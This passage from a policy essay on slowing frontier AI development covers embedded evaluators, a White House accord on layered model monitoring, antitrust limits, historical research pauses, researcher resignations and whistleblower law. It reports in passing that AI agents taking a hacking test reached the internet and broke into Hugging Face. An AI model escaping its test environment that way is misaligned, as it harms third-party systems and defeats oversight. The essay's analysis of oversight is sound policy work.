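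In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He likened Goodfire's role to contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A pilot is a reasonable start, but six weeks on one set of tests is not lasting access, and the assessors couldn't tell a rival whether OpenAI was secretly training a stronger model.

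#### Who pays, and what bank examiners can do

Anthropic says that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. Its arrangement with Accenture only partly meets that standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture and that it admitted pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in people trusting the technology.

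Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a problem that pooled funding would not solve. He noted that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator in the same office with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for one, and may not want to offend a future employer in the meantime. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods for assessors, which could reduce the problem if they are long enough.

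Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators was the government examiners who work inside the largest banks. Karpf replied that examiners are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them and can punish what they find. American examiners can demand documents and order a bank to stop a practice. Banks pay for much of this supervision through compulsory fees, but they can't choose their examiner or send one away. Examiners must, however, keep most of their findings secret. AI evaluators, by contrast, can publish much of what they find but can't compel a company to do anything. Amodei has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, which would meet part of Karpf's objection.

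Examiners with legal power can still miss trouble. In 2012 a trading group at JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion even though dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. The trades took place in London, and few of the examiners were watching that office. An AI evaluator assigned to one training run could similarly miss a problem in another.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

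1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts.

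Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. A working second layer of checks at OpenAI in June would have made someone outside the hacking test responsible for asking why agents were reaching the internet.

But the accord doesn't limit speed, so a company could satisfy all four layers while training as fast as its chips allowed. The reports go to the company's own board, so its rivals learn nothing from them that would make slowing down safer. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually include a common limit.

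The accord is also voluntary and adds no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". Meta joined the accord even though its chief executive had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, and he may well have been able to sign because the text doesn't mention speed. But Mowshowitz notices that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. A weak common standard can give companies an excuse to drop their stricter promises.

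### What competition law allows

American and European law both prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition, and good intentions are not a general defence. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn a few kinds almost automatically, including a bare agreement between rivals to restrict output. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among its examples of what is forbidden, and an agreement to slow AI development comes close to fitting that description.

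The risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Agreement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings, such as a dangerous test result | Usually lawful if companies leave out prices, launch dates and product plans | Usually lawful on the same condition |
| Common safety standards | Usually lawful if the standards have a sound technical basis and don't unfairly exclude rivals | Usually lawful if the process is open and companies remain free to do better |
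| A joint limit on training or capability | Dangerous, because a court could treat it as a limit on output | Dangerous, because it limits technical development, though an exemption is possible |

AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making an argument similar to one the American Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had a rule against competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

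In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. An agreement to slow AI development would have the opposite purpose, since it would allow more time to make a dangerous technology safe, and that should count in its favour. But the case shows that an agreement about the pace of technology can be illegal even if the companies don't fix prices.

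Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could each promise to pause without discussing it with the others, or learn about one another's failed tests from a shared auditor. These methods reduce the antitrust risk but don't remove it. American courts have found illegal agreements among rivals who never dealt with each other directly, when each made the same bargain with a middleman and expected the others to do so too. A promise to stop if named rivals also stop is even riskier, because an enforcer could read it as an invitation to collude. Unfortunately, a company in an assurance game needs to make this kind of conditional promise.

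Both systems allow exemptions, but they work differently. European companies can use an exemption without asking permission if their agreement meets four conditions. The agreement must bring economic or technical benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, impose only necessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place. A short pause after a specific dangerous finding might meet all four, but an open-ended limit on progress would be less likely to meet the last two.

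In the United States, Congress usually grants antitrust exemptions for particular purposes. In 2015 it protected companies that shared information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, and the government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer protects them only from the department, and private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses. The White House Accord doesn't provide an exemption, since a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a pact with companies.

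In September Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, while Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Both were right, but about different measures. Companies can admit evaluators and share most safety findings now, but a joint speed limit probably needs an exemption, or a law that imposes the limit directly so that companies don't have to agree on one. American courts also protect companies that lobby together, even for laws that would benefit them, so executives can lawfully ask Congress together for a limit, although agreeing on one themselves might be illegal.

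### How nuclear companies policed one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best example of rivals in a dangerous industry checking one another's safety. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. They recovered in time, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

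The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had operators shut down other reactors from the same manufacturer until they had made changes. It also stopped licensing new plants for a time, and public opposition grew. A well-run company could now lose its business because of a badly run one across the country, a dependence reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

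The companies founded INPO in December 1979, and every American operator of a nuclear plant joined. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are secret from the public, but the chief executives hear one another's at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poor grade has to face people whose own plants depend on his improving. An insurer that the nuclear companies own together adds financial pressure to this embarrassment by requiring them to belong to INPO and considering their grades when it sets premiums.

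Peer pressure sometimes failed without the regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the chairman and the president soon left. After that, the companies had good reason to take INPO seriously, because they had seen that ignoring it could end in a government shutdown.

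American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, largely because they broke down less and spent less time shut down for maintenance. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though the regulator also became stricter, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. But inspectors from both INPO and the regulator missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

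As with nuclear companies in 1979, an incident at one AI company can affect the whole industry. After the Hugging Face incident, politicians discussed rules for all AI companies, not just OpenAI, and Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had been its own. But nuclear companies were mostly local monopolies, so they could show one another how they ran their plants without losing customers. They could also usually recover the cost of improvements through electricity bills, and safer plants ran for more hours and earned more.

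Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival would see what they most want to hide. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, more people agreed than disagreed that AI companies should scrutinise one another, but the idea was among the least popular. A permanent staff of independent inspectors would suit AI better than visiting engineers from competitors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's safety body, never asked its members to produce less electricity, so its record is much stronger evidence for joint inspection and common standards than for a joint limit on the speed of AI development.

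### Who gains from a slowdown

The night Amodei's essay came out, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that serve themselves. According to Berkowitz, Sacks also objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up.

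Karpf starts from nearly the opposite position, that Amodei's fears are sincere and AI companies need regulation. But he objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was then ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also objects that Anthropic could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He would rather the government enforce existing laws and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Sacks approved of the White House Accord as a case of companies accepting responsibility, while Karpf expects self-regulation of that kind to fail.

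A limit on the rate of progress protects the leading company, while a ceiling on capability helps those behind. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and both normally progress at the same speed. If both slow to half speed, B needs twelve months to reach A's present capability, so A's lead doubles. If instead neither may go beyond A's present capability, B catches up in six months. Karpf's suspicion has some basis, because Amodei's plan calls for limits on the rate, and he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

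Anthropic replies that it acted first and alone. It gave METR access before any law required it to, and METR promptly published an uncomfortable report on how fast the company was moving. OpenAI paused training within two weeks of Sacks's challenge, and in November Anthropic delayed a training run. These steps are only a partial answer to the charge that the companies would do nothing unless the government also restrained their rivals, because the delays were short and may have sacrificed little capability.

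An agreement that benefits its members can still make everyone safer. Companies keep an agreement more reliably when it is in their financial interest, and nuclear companies joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to save their own businesses. Whether an agreement serves its members matters less than whether the leading AI companies would accept terms that could end their lead, such as a ceiling that lets rivals catch up or an outside auditor with the authority to stop their work. Anthropic has said it would support a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself, and OpenAI has proposed ceilings on capability, but neither has yet given an outsider that authority.

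## What researchers, universities and research funders can stop

A frontier developer depends on researchers, even if it refuses to let an outside auditor stop its work. Researchers can decline a project, withhold a result, speak out or quit. Journals, university committees and funders can also hinder the work.

| Lever | Who holds it | How others get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | Researchers | Someone else does the work |
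| Refusing publication | Authors, journals, conferences | Another team posts the method online |
| Conditions on grants | Public and private funders | The researcher finds other money |
| Committee review | Universities | The project moves to a company or another country |
| Public statements | Anyone | Those in charge ignore them |
| Resignation and whistleblowing | Employees | The company hires replacements |

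Statements, resignations and whistleblowing can stop a project only if they persuade someone with the power to stop it, or persuade enough colleagues to leave. Biologists have more experience with these methods than AI researchers do, and halts in their field held best when nearly everyone able to do the work relied on the same few funders.

### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. He wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily that year where Berg and about eighty others discussed the hazards until midnight. Other biologists objected, and Berg put the experiment off.

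By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many more laboratories would soon be able to do such experiments. Scientists at a conference on nucleic acids that June decided to make their concerns public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*.

On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. They only advised caution about a third kind, which joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. The signers were among the people best placed to do the experiments, so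 they were giving up research opportunities of their own.

Nobody could enforce this moratorium, yet no scientist is known to have broken it. Few laboratories had the technique, and anyone who ignored the letter would have needed reviewers from the same small community to approve their papers and grants.

From 24 to 27 February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. Lawyers warned them that they could be liable for laboratory accidents, which seems to have focused their attention. The participants agreed to match each experiment to a level of containment. *CRISPR as agent* considers the four levels of physical containment the meeting's most significant outcome. The scientists also planned to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Most work could resume, but the most dangerous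 experiments remained off limits. *Trust in Science* describes the meeting as refining and partly lifting the ban.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set out the containment levels, prohibited some experiments, and required universities to set up committees to review the work. NIH could withdraw a grant from anyone who broke them. It used that kind of power in 1981 against Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval.

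The guidelines did not bind companies such as Genentech, a biotechnology pioneer that Boyer had co-founded two months before NIH issued them. Congress considered bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everyone but passed none, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Critics also complain that the organisers kept some topics off the agenda, including biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* uses press coverage from the early 1970s to show that people outside the laboratories were already worried about the second topic. The public had almost no say at Asilomar. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents looked into them. In February 1977 the city passed its own version of the guidelines into law.

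NIH began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978, when the risks looked smaller than scientists had feared. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can keep to a short pause when they expect to resume, but weaker evidence about a long one, because nobody had to give up a valuable technology permanently or watch a rival take it.

### Bird flu, 2011–2017

H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had paid for both projects. The public heard of the viruses only after they had been made, so the argument began with whether to publish the methods.

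- In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The journals held the papers.
- On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily.
- In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind. The American government also told its agencies to review research of this kind for possible misuse.
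- In May and June 2012 the journals published the papers in full.
- On 23 January 2013 the researchers ended their pause in countries that had decided on safety rules. Those with American money had to wait for a new funding policy, which came the next month.

The 60-day pause had lasted a year, partly because the researchers had set its length but no condition for resuming. The pause was voluntary, and the advisory board could not give orders to journals. The Dutch government had more power, and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*.

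The US government imposed the next stop as a funder of research. In 2014 its laboratories had accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. On 17 October that year, the White House halted new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. People call this "gain-of-function" research, though the phrase also covers a lot of harmless biology. The White House also asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. NIH at first told scientists on about twenty existing projects to stop, then let roughly half of the projects continue.

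NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years. Under the rule that replaced it, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services had to weigh the risks and benefits before the department paid for work expected to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

Critics objected that the panel met in secret, that it reviewed only a handful of projects, and that the rule did not apply to privately funded research. Many virologists complained instead that the original pause was too broad, because it had covered routine work on vaccines and surveillance.

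The rule also depended on grantees to recognise and report a dangerous result. In 2016, NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, continue experiments on bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, on condition that it stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This was a reasonable trigger, with a measurement and a required action, but only the grantee was measuring. NIH said in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have become it. In January 2025 the US health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy.

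### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. It could therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

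On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. The scientists thought a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They asked funders not to pay for attempts to make one, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, since these could make long-lasting drugs. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

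Institutions have responded mainly with meetings and recommendations. In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar called for the world not to create mirror life. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a meeting on the subject in June, and the University of Manchester hosted another in September. An expert committee at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. None of these bodies can stop a laboratory, but funders could do much more, because creating a mirror cell would take years of expensive work before there was any product to sell.

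Sceptics consider the danger speculative and fear that restrictions will spread to useful chemistry. The mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins, is the hard case because it would help drug researchers but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. A rule that bans only the mirror cell itself is easy to agree on, but it leaves scientists free to complete nearly everything needed to build one.

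Mirror life comes closest to escaping the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers warned about mirror life before anyone had built it, invested heavily in it or come to depend on it, and some of the people giving it up were those who knew how to pursue it. AI researchers issued their best-known warning much later in their technology's development.

### From the 2023 letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter had famous signatories, but the reference page *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that developers did not adopt the pause. Sam Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company had plenty of other work under way. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI,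 which later trained its own frontier models.

People inside the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. It asks the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. The reason it gives is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

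*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories made on the first day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison reported a total of 1,324 by early August. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces an early count by company, with staff numbers estimated from LinkedIn.

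| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signatories disagreed about what they wanted the tools for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes more reluctant supporters. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the rules would not grow too broad. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

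Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the wording too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, so readers and signatories could understand it differently. Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. He is probably right, but the vagueness also makes the number of signatures weak evidence of how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

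OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI employees were therefore hardly rebelling against their employers. They asked a government to prepare something and continued their own work, unlike Berg and his colleagues, who in 1974 named the experiments they would stop and then stopped them. But the statement did let each company's staff see that people at the other companies were worried too, which matters in an assurance game. Within two months, several chief executives had endorsed pacing.

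### What employees can do by refusing or leaving

Employees at companies developing AI have pushed their employers to reverse decisions before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies took up the work. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. He returned within five days. The board had to take the threat seriously because nearly all the staff had made it together and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

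A smaller group has much less leverage. If all 546 Anthropic employees in the early count had quit and the company had needed six months to replace them, it would have lost about 5% of a year's work, or 18 days, assuming everyone contributes equally. The loss could be larger because the signatories include co-founders and research leaders, but it could also shrink as AI does more of the research. The 2026 resignations came one at a time, so any effect they had came from what the people who left said.

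#### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had left Anthropic. In the thread explaining why, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

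People who resigned earlier had given similar warnings. This time, senior staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

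Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he considered it by far the more responsible of his two employers. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company. He still held shares in OpenAI.

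Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. This is only partly fair. Coxon's thread had less advice for ordinary readers, but in it he supported pacing agreements between American companies, said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities, and urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

#### David Robinson

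David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He left after three and a half years, explaining in The Atlantic on 3 October that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted frontier developers to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central objection that releasing a product and fixing its problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson's complaint is more specific than Coxon's and harder to dismiss, because he had seen how OpenAI prepared one launch after another. It also suggests that a new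 trigger would not be enough if staff had no time to apply it properly.

#### Whether to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio also describes his years of motivated reasoning, when he believed what let him keep doing work he loved.

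Bengio invited people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. But he conceded that staff inside a company have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main argument for staying. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who supports restraining AI capabilities, gave a version of this argument in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explaining that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Holden Karnofsky, who also works there, told Robert Wiblin that a company could compete to win and still prioritise safety.

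Whether a researcher should leave an AI company depends largely on who would replace them. Suppose a safety researcher removes 5 units of risk a year inside a company and could remove 2 outside. If a replacement would remove 4, the company removes 1 unit less, and leaving does more good than harm. If the replacement would remove only 2, the company removes 3 units less, and leaving does more harm than good. For someone whose work makes models more capable, a good replacement cancels most of the benefit of leaving. But that person also lacks the main excuse for staying, which is that safety depends on them.

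The argument for staying can also justify too much, because employees who believe their company is the most responsible one can come to see almost any step that keeps it ahead as a safety measure. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer, describes how this happened there in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

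Some people have left AI companies to work for evaluators, a middle course between staying and campaigning from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that the public will not support restraint unless it can see what the companies are doing. Joining an evaluator seems the best use of a safety researcher's inside knowledge if evaluators have real access. Staying probably makes more sense for someone who can delay a launch. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He has more power to act on that opinion than anyone who has resigned.

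### What whistleblower laws protect

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to give up such agreements, to let people report risks anonymously, and not to punish those who go public when other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks from AI come from legal conduct.

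California's SB 53 has dealt with part of this since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act itself. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what is happening to the report. The protection has three important limits:

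- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to critical safety risks. An ordinary engineer who stumbles on a danger has to rely on more general laws.
- It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. It does not cover a post on social media or an article in a magazine.
- A danger has to meet the act's high threshold for catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

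The law would therefore not have covered Coxon's thread, since he was a pretraining researcher who took a general concern to the public. Robinson may have had a job the law covers, but went to The Atlantic rather than to an authority. Both had decided to leave, so they may not have needed the protection, which matters more to people who want to keep their jobs. Bot Mutiny mentions that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified, and colleagues with something to report may not want to test what the company allows.

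Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees who give warnings, wherever in the country they work. These measures do not require anyone to investigate the danger or stop the work.

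### How far universities and funders reach

NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA research because most of the scientists concerned needed its money, but frontier AI developers do not need public research grants. According to Stanford University's AI Index, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. These companies own or rent their computers, pay their own researchers and publish on their own websites. If a public funder banned its grantees from training frontier models, the ban would have little effect, because most of them could not afford to train one anyway.

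University committees work under rules that don't cover most of the danger. American ethics boards review research to protect participants, and under federal regulations they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could stop a student from testing a manipulative chatbot on unsuspecting volunteers, but it would have no reason to stop the student from publishing a method that made chatbots more manipulative.

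Stanford's AI institute has tried to fill this gap through its grants. Before it releases money, researchers have to describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel from several disciplines responds. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Other universities could copy this cheaply, though such a review covers only researchers who apply for the funding.

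Withholding or rejecting research also has limited effect. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. That August two recent computer science graduates released a copy of similar size they had trained themselves, and OpenAI released the full version in November. Conferences can reject papers, and in 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. But rejection hurts a doctoral student much more than a company, which may not want to publish its best methods anyway.

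Academic control is more useful in specialised AI for biology, where universities and non-profits still build leading models. The team that built Evo 2, a 2025 model that can write DNA sequences, chose to train it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. This made the model worse at a dangerous task but left it useful for research. The protection is partial, because someone with the missing data could train the model further.

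Universities also train many of the people companies hire. About 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022. Professors can teach safety, warn students about particular employers, or help them find work elsewhere. But a doctorate takes around five years, so these steps are a poor response to an early warning that needs action within months.

Researchers can act faster as independent evaluators. Academics can publish an unwelcome result without risking a product launch, and they can develop tests that every company uses. Dawn Song, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, cites two such tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI agents can now find and exploit real software flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. But Song is also a vice-president at Meta, so a university post does not guarantee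 independence. Even independent academics can usually test only the models that a company chooses to release. Companies could give them earlier access, or a law could require it.

Public funders may do more by paying for alternatives than by threatening to withdraw support. Bengio says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. Governments could also fund evaluators and give them enough computing power to repeat a company's tests. None of this would stop a frontier developer from training its next model. In October 2026 more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, asked for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Leading AI scientists now have to ask governments to intervene, whereas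 in 1974 a few of the leading scientists in a field could agree to stop and expect the rest to follow.

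## What investors, lenders and insurers can change

Frontier developers need private money, though they can manage without public research grants. Anthropic has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). That is about eleven years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so the company is relying on rapid growth, outside funding or both. Funders can attach conditions, but each way of doing so requires something that AI investors often lack.

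| Tool | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Conditions on new funding | The company can't get the money elsewhere without the conditions |
| Board seats | A majority of directors who are willing to delay a product |
| Shareholder resolutions | Shares that carry votes, and no founder with a majority |
| Risk disclosure in a public offering | Investors who pay less when the risks are worse |
| Loan terms | A safety condition that lenders can measure, and a penalty the company would notice |
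| Insurance exclusions and premiums | A company that needs cover, and an insurer that can judge the danger |
| Selling out | Too few other buyers |

An investor could, for example, pay half the money up front and the rest after an outside evaluator confirms that the company has fixed its monitoring. No frontier developer is publicly known to have accepted such terms.

### OpenAI's delayed offering

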